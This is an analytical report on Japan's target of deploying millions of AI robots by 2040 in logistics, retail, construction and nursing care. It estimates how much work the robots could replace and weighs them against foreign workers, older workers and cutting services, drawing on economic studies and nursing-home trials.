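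According to the roadmap, 52 logistics companies went bankrupt in 2025 because they could not find enough workers, the second-highest number of any industry. Companies have begun to develop or introduce robots for many logistics tasks, but the industry as a whole has not adopted them.

The main obstacle in logistics is that most companies are small, and few handle enough goods to justify the investment. A warehouse usually needs several robots at once, as well as software to connect them to its stock system, and maintenance is fairly expensive. The volume of goods also rises and falls. A warehouse that needs 12 robots before New Year and five in February must either pay for seven idle machines or hire extra people at the busiest time. The owner also risks losing the customer for whom the system was built.

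Most of the technical problems come from variety. Boxes differ in size and strength, so a gripper may drop one and crush the next. Drivers don't park in the same place each time, so a loading robot has to adjust. Robots sharing an aisle can block one another. Tasaka told the council that putting goods down neatly is very important in logistics and that developers should give it more attention. If a robot leaves a box crooked on the pallet, the whole stack may fall.

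The planned number of robots is very high for the amount of work. The logistics target alone would supply four robots for every five workers METI expects Japan to need in 2040 to carry and move goods across all industries. The comparison leaves out drivers, and the robots would do some of their work too, but it still suggests that officials expect either very wide use of robots or fairly low output from each one.

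### Shops

The number of robots in retail would rise from 70,000 in 2030 to 1.53 million in 2040. Shops would first use them to clean floors and restock drinks, which the roadmap lists as tasks where development or use has started. Cooking and restocking other goods would come next, followed by cleaning kitchen equipment and serving at the till in the 2030s.

This order does not match the shortage that shops report. In the roadmap, 61.8% of supermarket operators say they lack part-time staff for the tills. Robots could still help indirectly, because an employee who no longer has to fill the drinks shelf can work at the till. But the robot would have to work without much supervision. A small shop with one person on duty gains little if that person has to keep freeing the robot when it gets stuck in a narrow aisle.

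Price is the first obstacle officials name. Existing subsidies go only to small and medium-sized companies, not to the large chains that could bring the price down by ordering thousands of identical robots. Sakuma, who spoke about retail at the February meeting, also said that each company has its own cleaning standards and its own way of recording product data, so a robot maker has to adapt its system for every chain. Sakuma wanted the industry to agree on common data.

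Tomioka argued that the hardware was already good enough in principle for shops, factories and warehouses, and that the biggest problem was the cost of collecting recordings of robots at work. Developers need enormous amounts of data even for one type of task, and still more for a robot to work in a shop it has never seen. To break the deadlock between high prices and low demand, Tomioka advised the government to work closely with one or two committed companies and produce a large success early, instead of coordinating many companies at once.

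Retail and wholesale together employed about 15.4% of Japan's workers in 2024, or about 10.5 million people at today's level of employment. The 2040 target for retail would mean one robot for every seven of these workers. The ratio within retail alone would be higher, since the 10.5 million includes wholesale workers.

### Building sites

Civil engineering and building share a target of 30,000 robots in 2030 and 620,000 in 2040. Construction employs a little under 5 million people, so the 2040 target is about one robot for every eight workers.

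In building, officials want robots to take the simple jobs that use up skilled workers' time. The early tasks are carrying materials, cleaning, recording and measuring work, and marking out (drawing lines on the floor to show where walls and fittings go). Some products for marking out and measuring are already close to the market. In civil engineering, the tasks include surveying, digging, loading and levelling earth, and inspecting bridges and tunnels.

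A building site is difficult for a robot because it changes every day. A corridor that was clear on Monday may contain a stack of plasterboard on Tuesday, so the robot needs a new map. Floors have steps and gaps, wireless signals are unreliable, and somebody may have to open a door or operate the temporary lift for it. A machine may lose its satellite position and its view in a tunnel or a dusty excavation.

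The main obstacle in the roadmap is cost. Doing the work by hand is often cheaper, and contractors cannot easily predict how much a robot would save because every site is different. Many specialist contractors are tiny companies that cannot afford a robot or find someone to operate it. Ishida, a council member who spoke about construction, said that robots must cost less than the labour they replace, and suggested cheap machines that contractors could lease in large numbers, repair services throughout the country, and specialist firms that would bring robots to a site and do the work with them. Small contractors, such as a plastering company with six employees, would then not need to own a robot.

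Ishida warned that Chinese robots are spreading rapidly in construction, according to METI's minutes. Ishida wanted the government to support Japanese makers of carrying and security robots soon, so that they could produce enough machines to compete on price with them.

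## How much work the robots could take over, and the alternatives to them

The target is a number of machines, so a robot that restocks drinks for a few hours a night counts the same as one that moves boxes for 20 hours a day. Under the strategy, AI robots would supplement human labour at first and replace more of it later, but it includes no estimate of how many workers 10 million robots would replace.

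### From robots to workers

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

Workers replaced = robots × (hours run × share of time functioning × relative speed − human hours) ÷ full-time hours

"Hours run" are the hours a year when the employer wants the robot to work. The share of time functioning is the share of those hours left after breakdowns, charging and waiting for help. Relative speed is 50% if the robot takes twice as long as a person. "Human hours" are the hours a year people spend supervising the robot, repairing it and handling exceptions such as a dropped bottle. In the examples below, a full-time worker works 2,000 hours a year, or 250 eight-hour days.

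Suppose a supermarket robot restocks drinks for four hours a night on 300 nights a year, or 1,200 hours. It functions for 75% of that time and is half as fast as a person, so it does 450 hours of human work. An employee spends ten minutes a night freeing it when it gets stuck and picking up what it drops, or 50 hours a year. That leaves a net saving of 400 hours, a fifth of a full-time worker's year. Ten million such robots would do the work of 2 million full-time workers.

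The next table applies the formula to three sets of inputs. They are assumptions for illustration, not measurements or forecasts.

| | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours run per year | 1,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Share of time functioning | 70% | 80% | 95% |
| Speed relative to a person | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Human time per hour run | 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Work done, in human hours | 210 | 1,000 | 3,040 |
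| Human hours spent on the robot | 150 | 250 | 200 |
| Hours saved per robot | 60 | 750 | 2,840 |
| Workers replaced per robot | 0.03 | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| Workers replaced by 10 million robots | 0.3 million | 3.75 million | 14.2 million |

The highest forecasts are for a shortage of about 11 million workers in 2040 if Japan hardly adapts. The robots would cover about a third of that gap in the middle case and less than 3% in the pessimistic case. They would cover all of it only if each robot saved 2,200 hours of work a year, more than a full-time employee works.

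Ten million robots like the one in the supermarket would save 2 million workers, as many as METI estimates AI, robots and training will save together. METI finalised that estimate before the liaison conference added the robot target, so the estimate may not allow for so many robots. If it does, METI expected each one to do little work.

Today's AI robots are probably closest to the pessimistic case. According to the roadmap, they can do only simple work and have problems with speed and precision. Mobile robots need laborious preparation and occasional help from staff, because they lose track of their position, keep taking detours or fall over. Developers have 14 years to improve the robots, but the optimistic case would still be hard to reach, because it would mean replacing 14 million people when METI expects Japan to need about 33 million hands-on workers in 2040. Many robots would probably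 run out of suitable tasks before they reached 4,000 hours a year.

The formula leaves out three complications. If 10 million is a cumulative count and robots last five years, only about 8.1 million would be running in 2040, which lowers the middle result to 3 million workers. But the forecasts count people, including part-timers. If the average worker does 1,600 hours a year, 3.75 million full-time workers do the work of 4.7 million average ones. Robots may also do work that nobody would have paid a person to do. If a security robot patrolled a building every hour where a guard used to go every four hours, only a quarter of its patrols would save labour.

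### Speed and working hours matter most

The table below shows how many millions of workers the robots would replace if one input at a time were changed from its middle value to its pessimistic or optimistic value. In the middle case, they would replace 3.75 million.

| Input changed | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a person | 1.75 | 6.75 |
| Hours run per year | 1.5 | 6.0 |
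| Share of time functioning | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Human time per hour run | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Speed makes the largest difference to how much work a robot can do, closely followed by hours. A 10% improvement in speed would help as much as a 10% improvement in the share of time the robot functions, but speed has more room to improve. A robot that already functions 80% of the time can improve that share by only a quarter, while a slow robot could become several times faster.

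The amount of human help a robot needs matters much more when the robot is slow. In the pessimistic case, the robot does less than 13 minutes' worth of human work in an hour and needs nine minutes of help. If it needed 13 minutes, the employer would lose labour by using it. Reducing the help to three minutes would raise the pessimistic total from 300,000 workers to 800,000.

Developers can make robots faster, but the number of hours a robot works depends mostly on the customer. A small shop may have only three hours of restocking a day. A robot that could also clean the floor would have more to do, which is a good reason to want multi-purpose robots. At larger sites, robots can lose working time by blocking one another or travelling empty. Spreading 10 million robots over many small workplaces would help officials reach the target, but each robot might then work very little.

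### What factory robots did to employment

The formula assumes that employers use robots to do the same work with fewer people, but they may instead produce more. When a car factory buys welding robots, it needs fewer workers per car. Its costs also fall, so it can lower its prices, sell more cars and hire people for the tasks robots can't do. Economists call the fall in workers per car a substitution effect and the hiring that comes from higher sales a scale effect.

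*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) found that the scale effect was larger in Japan from 1978 to 2017. A growing company buys robots and hires people at the same time, so simply comparing robot numbers with jobs would have been misleading. The study used robot prices instead, drawing on Japan Robot Association surveys of robot makers that recorded the number and value of robots sold, by industry and task. In 1982, makers of cars and other transport equipment spent about 46% of their robot budgets on welding robots, while makers of electrical machinery spent about 76% on assembly robots. Welding robots then became much cheaper, while assembly robots fell less in price, so the economists could compare industries whose robot prices had fallen by different amounts.

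A 1% fall in robot prices raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%. The result held when the economists left out the industries that bought the most robots, and when they used export prices, which depend less on Japanese demand. The version published in 2024 has the same main result.

They also compared local areas and found that one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2%, while Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that it lowered employment by 1.6% in the United States. Part of the difference may be because Japan adopted robots very early and made them at home, according to a summary of the research from METI's research institute, RIETI.

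These estimates do not show that robots raised employment in Japan as a whole. Comparing industries removes any change that affected them all equally, so the comparison can detect workers moving to industries with cheaper robots but not a change in the national total. The local gains were also mainly in manufacturing. In an earlier regional study, Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) found no clear relationship between robots and total employment, though they too found a positive one in manufacturing.

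Studies from other countries are just as mixed. German factories lost about two jobs for each additional robot, but service jobs grew and total local employment did not fall, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). In the review *Technology and jobs* (2022), 36% of the robot studies supported a net gain in employment and 21% a net loss, while many others found a negligible effect. But 13 of the 15 studies that examined whether robots replaced workers in some of their tasks found that they did.

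Extra jobs may not help a country short of workers, because a growing factory may hire its new workers away from a building firm or a care home. Japan would become richer, but its labour shortage might not shrink. This was less of a concern for much of the period that Adachi and colleagues studied, because the working-age population was still growing until the mid-1990s.

The scale effect will probably be weaker in many of the 18 fields than it was in car factories. A car maker can export what it cannot sell at home, but a supermarket in a shrinking town will not sell many more drinks just because a robot stocks the shelves. A larger share of the robots' work would therefore replace human work, which is what the government wants. Studies of nursing homes, which the next section discusses, are a better guide to such workplaces than studies of welding robots.

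Adachi and colleagues' estimates for factory robots give some guidance on demand. If AI robots followed the same pattern, halving their price would nearly triple the number in use. But factory arms also became more capable as they became cheaper, so the estimates include the effect of better machines. They don't show how much help a robot needs in a crowded shop, since a factory arm usually repeats one movement behind a fence.

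Labour shortages can also lead companies to buy robots. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing populations adopted more industrial robots. They argue this is because ageing leaves fewer middle-aged people, who do much of the manual work in factories. This supports the Japanese government's hope that the shortage will create a market for robots. But in Japan, the number of robots per 1,000 workers rose quickly in the 1980s, then levelled off or fell from the 1990s on, even though the population was ageing fast. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to ageing machines, a shrinking manufacturing sector and weak investment. So companies short of workers may still not buy robots if they see little reason to invest in Japan.

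### Foreign workers

Japan had 2,571,037 foreign workers at the end of October 2025, according to the labour ministry's *「外国人雇用状況」の届出状況まとめ*. That was 268,450 (11.7%) more than a year earlier. Manufacturing employed about a quarter of them, and the number in health care and welfare grew by 25.6%.

At this pace, immigration adds about as much labour each year as the robot programme would in the middle case. It would take about 716,000 robots to do the work of 268,450 full-time workers, and Japan would have to install about 714,000 a year to reach 10 million at an even rate. This comparison slightly overstates the labour added by immigration, because some foreign workers are students with part-time jobs. But immigration adds labour much sooner. The 350,000 robots planned for 2030 would do the work of about 131,000 people in the middle case, less than half of one year's increase in foreign workers.

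The government limits the number of foreign workers in two programmes for fields with serious shortages. The specified skilled worker visa is for people who already have the skills for a job. A new training system will start replacing the technical intern programme in April 2027 and will let trainees change employers after one or two years. In January 2026 the cabinet set ceilings for the end of March 2029 of 805,700 skilled workers and 426,200 trainees, or 1,231,900 in total, according to the Ministry of Justice. Japan had about 783,000 skilled workers and technical interns in June 2025, so the ceilings allow for roughly 450,000 more. Some interns will stay on under the old rules and won't count towards the new limits.

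In factories and construction, the ceilings on foreign workers are much higher than the number of people robots are likely to replace by 2030. Construction has 199,500 places for foreign workers, while its 30,000 robots would replace only about 11,000 people in the middle case. Factories have 319,200 places, and their 160,000 robots would replace about 60,000 workers. Warehouses, which joined the foreign-worker programmes only this year, have 18,300 places, fewer than the roughly 30,000 workers that the 80,000 robots planned for logistics would replace, though some of those robots would make deliveries.

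Japan had 404,527 foreign workers with Specified Skilled Worker (i) status at the end of March 2026, half the limit and 105,373 more than a year earlier, according to the immigration authorities' *特定技能１号の受入れ見込数及び在留者数について* (2026). But restaurants had filled 95.4% of their places, and the government has stopped new admissions for them. This has hit restaurants outside the big cities hard, as Nippon.com reported in *Regional Eateries Hit Hard by Halt on New Foreign Worker Admissions* (2026).

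The government has begun to adjust the limits. As an emergency measure, it plans to resume admitting foreign workers for meal services in hospitals, welfare facilities and schools in April 2027, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to restart accepting foreign workers for meal services* (2026). In November, immigration officials proposed moving 20,000 care places from the training system to the skilled-worker programme while keeping the total at 160,700, according to 日本時事新聞's *育成就労・特定技能の運用方針改正案、介護の特定技能枠2万人増 建設は除雪従事に条件* (2026).

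Politics may limit immigration more than the supply of applicants does. Takaichi's government intends to decide by the end of March 2027 how many foreigners may live and work in Japan, according to Ziegler's *Japans Regierung prüft eine Obergrenze für die Einwanderung von Ausländern* (2026). Support for accepting more foreign workers fell below 60% in a Jiji Press poll, and more than a third of people were opposed, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Support for more foreign workers in Japan falls below 60%* (2026). A majority is still in favour, but falling support makes a large increase in the ceilings less likely.

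### Older workers, longer hours, software and fewer services

Japan will have about 39 million people aged 65 or over in 2040, so raising the share of them who work by one percentage point would add about 390,000 workers. If these extra workers were all full time, they would do as much work as a million robots in the middle case. Employers could hire them quickly because many are already trained. But METI's forecast already includes much of the possible increase in older people's employment. Older workers also often want short hours, and a 72-year-old may be happy to serve customers but unable to unload a lorry.

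Part-time workers could also work longer hours. If a million of them worked five more hours a week for 50 weeks, they would add as much labour as 125,000 full-time workers. They already know the job, so this could happen within months. But many married part-timers keep their earnings low to avoid paying their own social insurance contributions. Others look after children or parents, so longer hours for them would require more care staff.

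Software probably reduces the demand for labour the most, since METI expects generative AI to cut the need for clerks by about a third. A company can also give software to thousands of employees at once, while somebody has to build and install each robot. Software mostly saves office labour, but it can help hands-on workers indirectly, for instance by planning delivery routes so that drivers wait less at warehouses.

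The fastest way to save labour is to cut services. A shop staffed by two people that closes three hours earlier every day saves 2,190 hours of work a year, nearly as much as three robots would save in the middle case. This needs no new technology and can start next week. The harm to customers may be small if another shop nearby stays open late, or serious if the shop is the last one in a village. Reducing parcel deliveries or bus services involves the same trade-off. Robots are most valuable where cutting the service would do the most harm, which is not always where they are easiest to install.

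### Do robots complement the alternatives or delay them?

Robots could make the alternatives work better. If a machine lifts the boxes, an older warehouse worker can stay in the job longer. A part-timer could look after three cleaning robots and get more done in the same four hours. Foreign workers could keep construction firms running until robots are good enough to do the work, and then supervise the robots. The strategy includes some of this, with a prediction that robots will help a wider range of people take part in the workforce.

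The opposite concern is that officials and employers will wait for robots instead of acting now. Kimi Onoda, the minister responsible for policy on foreigners, wants a lower ceiling on foreign workers in the long run because she expects AI will soon be able to take over many tasks, according to *Japans Ministerin für Ausländerpolitik fordert niedrigere Obergrenze für die Aufnahme ausländischer Arbeitskräfte* (Ziegler, 2026). Onoda may be right about the 2040s. But even if all 350,000 robots planned for 2030 performed as well as in the optimistic case, they would replace only about 500,000 workers, fewer than the foreign workers Japan gained in the last two years with available figures.

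The timing matters because of how officials calculate the ceilings on foreign workers. According to *特定技能制度及び育成就労制度の受入れ見込数の算出方法について*, they set each field's ceiling by estimating its labour shortage, then subtracting the labour they expect to save through higher productivity and the people they expect employers to recruit in Japan, including women and older people. Suppose an industry lacks 20,000 workers, and officials expect machines to do the work of 8,000 and employers to recruit 5,000 in Japan. The ceiling is then 7,000 foreign workers. If the machines do the work of only 4,000, 4,000 jobs stay empty, and employers cannot fill them from abroad until officials change the ceiling.

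Employers can also invest too little in robots. A builder who can easily hire from abroad has less reason to buy one, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on ageing suggests that scarce labour encourages automation. Some difficulty in hiring may therefore help the robot programme. But overestimating robots does much more harm in care, where residents need help every day, than in a workshop that can delay an order.

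In *令和７年度有識者会議のフォローアップについて*, members of the expert panel on the foreign-worker programmes sensibly ask for objective, standard measures of productivity gains, realistic targets, and a check of the results before officials set new ceilings. Officials plan to review the results when they set the ceilings for the five years from April 2029. Japan should have many more AI robots at work by then, and employers could report how many hours each one runs and how much help it needs.

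## Robots in care homes and hospitals

Japan had about 2.15 million care workers in fiscal 2022 and will need about 2.72 million in fiscal 2040, according to the health ministry. The official shortfall of 570,000 workers is the difference between these two figures. The implementation roadmap plans for 700,000 care robots in the same year, about one for every four care workers needed.

The shortfall is the number of workers Japan has to add. Municipalities estimate how much care their residents will use, and prefectures work out how many workers that would take. The ministry adds up the results and subtracts the 2022 workforce of 2.15 million. Employers would therefore also have to keep all of those workers while the working-age population falls by about 11 million between 2026 and 2040. If they lose some to other industries, the shortage will be larger.

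Japan will need many of the extra workers before the robots arrive. The prefectures expected to need 250,000 more workers by fiscal 2026, or 63,000 a year, and another 320,000 over the following 14 years, or about 23,000 a year. The roadmap gives no number of care robots for 2030. Officials don't explain why, but all three of the early care tasks need technology that the first warehouse and shop robots will lack, so officials may not know how many to expect.

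To make up for the shortfall of 570,000 full-time workers, each of the 700,000 robots would have to save about 1,630 hours of work a year, or four and a half hours every day, after subtracting the time staff spend helping the robot. In the middle case of the previous section, a robot saves 750 hours a year, so 700,000 of them would replace about 260,000 workers, less than half of the shortfall. In the pessimistic case, they would replace 21,000.

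The government also aims to cut working time in care by 20% by 2040, or 96 minutes per worker in every eight-hour shift. The goal covers software and better organisation as well as robots. If care providers achieved it, they would need about 540,000 fewer workers, which would nearly close the gap.

### A care shift, task by task

On a typical morning, a care worker in a nursing home gets residents out of bed, takes them to the toilet, dresses them and brings them to the dining room. The worker hands out trays, helps some people eat, makes sure everyone takes the right medicine, and records what each person ate. Then the worker tidies rooms and gives baths. The roadmap starts with handing out trays, tidying rooms and keeping records, and leaves most of the other tasks until after about 2030.

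| Work | Planned for | Problems developers still have to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Serving and clearing meals and snacks | Before about 2030 | Narrow corridors, steps and lifts; setting food down on a resident's table |
| Tidying and cleaning rooms | Before about 2030 | Opening doors; cleaning under low beds; noticing that someone is asleep |
| Keeping care records | Before about 2030 | Understanding what is happening; avoiding errors and gaps; seeing in poor light |
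| Lifting and repositioning | After about 2030 | Supporting a person safely |
| Help with the toilet and nappies | After about 2030 | Protecting dignity and hygiene |
| Bathing, grooming and dressing | After about 2030 | Working safely in heat and humidity |
| Help with eating | After about 2030 | Giving only as much help as the resident needs |

Even the early tasks are harder than they sound. A wheeled robot can bring a trolley of trays to the dining room, but putting a tray in front of a resident takes finger movements that officials mostly expect robots to manage only after 2030. Many beds are too low for a cleaning robot to fit underneath, so the roadmap proposes technology that moves the bed. For record-keeping, developers would need an AI model with knowledge of care work that can interpret both images and text. It would have to recognise each resident's face before recording that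 the person had taken a medicine, because a wrong entry could lead a nurse to give a second dose.

Record-keeping also makes it less clear what the 700,000 robots are, since a terminal that records blood pressure and meals neither moves nor carries anything. The health ministry prefers the term "care technology", which covers bed sensors and software as well as lifting machines. Officials could reach the target much more easily by counting all of these, but the devices would do little of the physical work.

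Automating the three early tasks could probably cover only part of the shortfall. If the tasks take up 90 minutes of an eight-hour shift and robots save a third of that time, the 30 minutes saved per worker, across 2.72 million workers, would be equivalent to 170,000 people. If robots saved two-thirds of the time, it would be equivalent to 340,000. Both estimates are optimistic, because many care workers visit people at home, where there are no dining rooms to serve and a robot would have only one or two people to look after.

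### Why it is harder to touch a person than a box

Residents are harder for a robot to lift than boxes, which keep their shape. A resident may stiffen, slide sideways, grab the machine or cry out because of a sore shoulder. The person falls if the robot holds too loosely, and too tight a grip may bruise thin skin or break a bone. The robot therefore has to sense pressure continuously and adjust to each body, including bodies it has never lifted.

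Robots usually stop when something unexpected happens, but this safety measure doesn't work well when they are lifting people. In a warehouse, the worst result is normally a delay, whereas a robot that freezes with someone halfway out of bed leaves the person hanging and cannot safely let go. Developers have to design a safe way out of every stage of the lift, such as lowering the resident back onto the mattress. For bathing, they also have to allow for wet skin and steam on the cameras.

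Nobody has settled who is legally responsible when a robot hurts a resident. If a resident falls while a robot is lifting them, the cause may be the robot's AI, a worn part, the way the home set up the machine, or a strap that a care worker fastened badly. The roadmap lists this uncertainty as an obstacle, along with the lack of a clear safety classification for AI robots. General workplace rules that keep powerful robots behind fences are another obstacle. Officials plan to set out responsibilities and risk checks for care homes, and to consider guidelines on safety and personal data. Until they do, a cautious manager has good reason to buy robots that carry trays rather than robots that lift people.

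### Homes buy sensors and software more than lifting machines

Three-quarters of residential and overnight care services had at least one kind of care technology in September 2025, compared with half of day services and 40% of home-visit services. The table gives the latest figures for residential and overnight services, from the health ministry's fiscal 2025 survey.

| Technology | Share of services using it |
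|---|---|
| Care records and office systems | 56.4% |
| Monitoring sensors | 47.2% |
| Bathing aids | 26.2% |
| Intercoms and similar devices for staff | 22.3% |
| Transfer aids, for lifting and moving people | 15.8% |
| Mobility aids | 4.4% |
| Communication devices | 2.9% |
| Toileting aids | 2.2% |

The two most common technologies have spread quickly since fiscal 2022, when only 10.2% of these services had record systems and 30% had monitoring sensors. A typical sensor alerts staff when a resident wakes or leaves the bed, so they don't have to look into every room.

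Transfer aids and communication robots have done much worse, although the government has subsidised their development since 2013. In a market study for Japan's medical research agency, the Japan Research Institute (2025) blames price, devices that do not meet users' needs, a lack of evidence about their benefits, and homes that cannot choose a suitable device or do not know how to use it. The mix of reasons varies by device. A subsidy would help a home that wants a lifting machine but cannot afford one, but not a home whose staff don't use the machine they have.

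### Minutes saved in government trials

The health ministry has measured how much time care technology saves by recording what staff do before and after a home installs it. Across 38 homes, monitoring sensors cut the time each night worker spent on direct care and rounds by an average of 17 minutes. Across nine homes, record-keeping software saved each worker an average of about six minutes per shift on records, documents and coordination. Sensors that predict when a resident needs the toilet saved about three minutes per shift, because staff made fewer unnecessary trips.

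These savings are small next to the 96 minutes that the government's 2040 goal requires. Transfer aids look more promising for residents who otherwise need two helpers. With a machine, one worker could manage alone, and moving and lifting took nine fewer minutes of staff time per toilet visit. If ten residents in a home need this help four times a day, the home saves six hours of work a day. Physical help may therefore offer the larger savings, even though homes have bought few of the machines and AI robots for lifting are not due until the 2030s under the roadmap.

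The ministry tested monitoring sensors at 155 homes between fiscal 2020 and 2023 but took its final measurements only two or three months after installation, according to the Japan Research Institute. Staff reported less strain, and residents' well-being improved slightly. Nobody tested whether the sensors helped homes keep or recruit workers. In a separate project at eight nursing homes, some homes recorded fewer accidents at night and in the early morning, but attempts to improve residents' sleep had no clear effect.

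The ministry is running further trials in fiscal 2026, including some of transfer aids and AI. Most will take measurements in June, August and October, and the ministry plans to compile the results in January 2027. Measuring over four months is better than over two, but it is still too short to show whether a home will be using the machine two years later.

The ministry wants homes to use the saved time to cut overtime, give staff more holidays, train them and spend more time with residents. These are good uses and may persuade people to stay in the job, but they conflict with the aim of needing fewer workers. A home that spends the 17 minutes sitting with a worried resident still needs the same number of staff. The saved time reduces the 570,000 only if it lets a home manage with fewer staff or look after more people.

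### Did robots change how many people homes employ?

*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) examines 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% had some kind of robot, most often a monitoring system. As with factories, simply comparing homes with and without robots could have been misleading, in this case because a home that cannot find staff has more reason to buy a robot.

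The economists used subsidies to get around this problem. By 2017 some prefectures planned to subsidise about one robot per nursing home, while others planned none. The subsidies typically covered half the price, up to 100,000 yen per robot. If the prefectures' plans were unrelated to local staffing, differences in staffing that follow the subsidies should be due to the robots. The economists found no notable differences in labour markets between prefectures with and without subsidies, which supports this assumption without proving it.

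By this method, robots raised the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. All the increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem, but robots had no statistically significant effect on the actual turnover of care workers.

The staffing effect looks too large. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means about 12 more people, and it seems unlikely that a few sensors attracted so many. The simple comparison gave a difference of only 3% to 8% in staff numbers. The survey counted people, not hours, so ten new part-timers might have added only as much labour as four or five full-time workers. An earlier version of the research, summarised by Stanford HAI, also used subsidies but found little effect on overall staffing, and higher turnover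 among regular care workers. The findings on total staffing and turnover evidently depend on choices in the analysis, but both versions found more work by some non-regular staff.

Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre where Eggleston works, gives a possible explanation in its account of the study, *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. Robots may have made flexible work easier, and the Japan Nursing Association encourages such work to prevent burnout. For example, a nurse with a bad back might accept three mornings a week if a machine did the heavy lifting.

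A second study by three of the same economists, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), gives more believable numbers. It surveyed the same homes in early 2020 and again in 2022. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with a 3% increase in care staff, or about 1.2 people, according to the economists' summary for the Cato Institute. Fewer employees left as homes adopted more robots.

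Homes with more robots also used restraints less and had 26% fewer bedsores, according to ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024). But homes that adopted mobility robots, which help residents move about, had more falls, possibly because residents who feel steadier with a machine try to walk further than is safe.

These results are correlations, and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes between the two surveys. Good management may be the reason a home buys robots, keeps its staff and prevents bedsores. The sample was also small, as I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee* noted.

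Neither study found that homes with robots managed with fewer workers. This is good news for people who fear that robots will take care workers' jobs, but it is a problem for a plan to fill a shortage with robots. Robots would still ease the shortage if they brought people into care work or kept them in it, but not if homes with robots only took workers from other homes. The studies don't show how much of each happened. They also cover sensors and simple aids, so future robots that lift and wash people could have a different effect.

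### James Wright's fieldwork

The anthropologist James Wright is the best-known critic of Japan's care robots. For a doctorate he completed in 2018, he spent three months with engineers who ran a large state project on care robots. He then spent seven months in a nursing home that tried out three robots but kept none of them. They were Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal that responds to touch; and Pepper, a talking humanoid.

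Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that the machines made new work for staff, who had to move, clean, store, update and look after them. This work took time from talking and building relationships with residents, which he regards as the skilled part of the job. His book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, also argues that robots raise costs instead of saving money, according to the University of Tokyo (2023).

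The rejection of Hug was the most surprising, because more than 80% of the care workers reported back pain and Wright had expected them to welcome a lifting machine. They rejected it perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. One said that it moved residents "like a piece of luggage". The workers wanted to care for people with their own hands, so a better motor would not have answered their objection.

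There are good objections to Wright's findings. He studied one home and three machines, two of them for communication and entertainment, a kind few homes have bought. Monitoring sensors, which about half of residential services now use, need much less attention from staff. Lee and colleagues found that when robots took over some tasks, care workers spent more of their effort on work that needs a human touch, the opposite of what Wright saw. In a January 2020 survey of more than 700 nursing-home managers by Eggleston and colleagues, over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical burden on staff.

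That last reply is weaker evidence than it looks because it came from managers, not the staff who do the lifting. A manager may notice fewer sick days, while a care worker may notice that the machine is slow and upsets residents. Residents may have a different view from both, since someone who enjoys stroking Paro every afternoon benefits from it even if a care worker has to fetch it and clean its fur.

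Wright does not reject all technology. The same home adopted tablets for its records and later bought robot vacuum cleaners because staff did not want to clean the floors. These uses are close to two of the three early tasks in the roadmap, so his fieldwork supports the government's decision to start with housework and records. It gives much less support to the hope that staff will gladly hand over lifting and bathing once the technology works. He found that the engineers he studied had very little contact with care workers and residents, and he wants developers to involve both groups from the design stage onwards.

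### Who pays when the state sets the fees

The state fixes nursing home fees, so a home cannot raise prices to pay for a robot. It also has little room for more residents, since the main type of nursing home is about 97% full. Eggleston and colleagues found that robots had no significant effect on revenue growth. A robot therefore pays off only if the home spends less on staff or the government covers the cost.

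The government covers much of the cost of care homes' robots and other devices. A regional fund pays up to 1 million yen towards each transfer or bathing aid and up to 300,000 yen towards most other devices. It covers at least three-quarters of the price for homes that meet certain conditions and at least half for others. A separate budget of 22 billion yen focuses on monitoring sensors, record software and intercoms, and homes pay a fifth of the price.

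With this subsidy, a care home can recover its share of a lifting machine's cost even if the machine saves little work. If the machine costs 1 million yen and lasts five years, a home that pays a quarter of the price spends 50,000 yen a year. It recovers this if the machine saves 42 hours of work a year at 1,200 yen an hour. Without the subsidy, the machine would need to save 167 hours a year. Both figures are low for a machine that staff use every day, which again suggests that something other than price keeps transfer aids out of most homes. However, the home saves money only if it pays for fewer hours of work, though residents benefit if staff use the time for better care.

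Since 2024 the state has also paid higher fees to homes that keep using technology. The lower supplement is 10 fee units per resident per month and the higher one is 100. A unit is about 10 yen, so a home with 60 residents receives roughly 72,000 or 720,000 yen a year. To get the higher payment, a home must use monitoring sensors, intercoms and record software together, divide work sensibly among its staff, and prove that the changes produced results. It must also report every year on working time, residents' well-being and staff stress. In May 2025, 21.8% of eligible services received the lower payment and only 2.5% the higher one. The paperwork may be worthwhile for a large home, but a small one could spend much of the money producing the data.

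### Fewer staff for homes that use technology

Care homes must normally have at least one full-time-equivalent care worker or nurse for every three residents. Since 2024 the government has allowed some homes to have 0.9 if they use technology well. The exception applies to "specified facilities", which are mostly private homes with care, and not to ordinary public-insurance nursing homes.

For a home with 90 residents, the minimum falls from 30 full-time workers to 27. The home has to be staffed day and night, so if everyone works 40 hours a week, the average number of people on duty at any moment falls from 7.1 to 6.4. Managers would feel the difference most at night, when few people are on duty.

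Before a home can use sensors to reduce its staff, it must test the new arrangement for at least three months with normal staffing. A committee that includes care staff then checks data on safety, quality of care and workload, and the home submits the data to the local authority. The home must also give staff proper breaks, train them, inspect the equipment regularly, arrange for people who live nearby to come in during emergencies, and keep visiting residents who need visits.

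The case for the exception is that a fixed staffing minimum can make labour-saving technology pointless. If a home already has the fewest workers the law allows, a robot that does three people's work cannot reduce the home's wage bill or free those three people to work at a nearby home that is short of staff.

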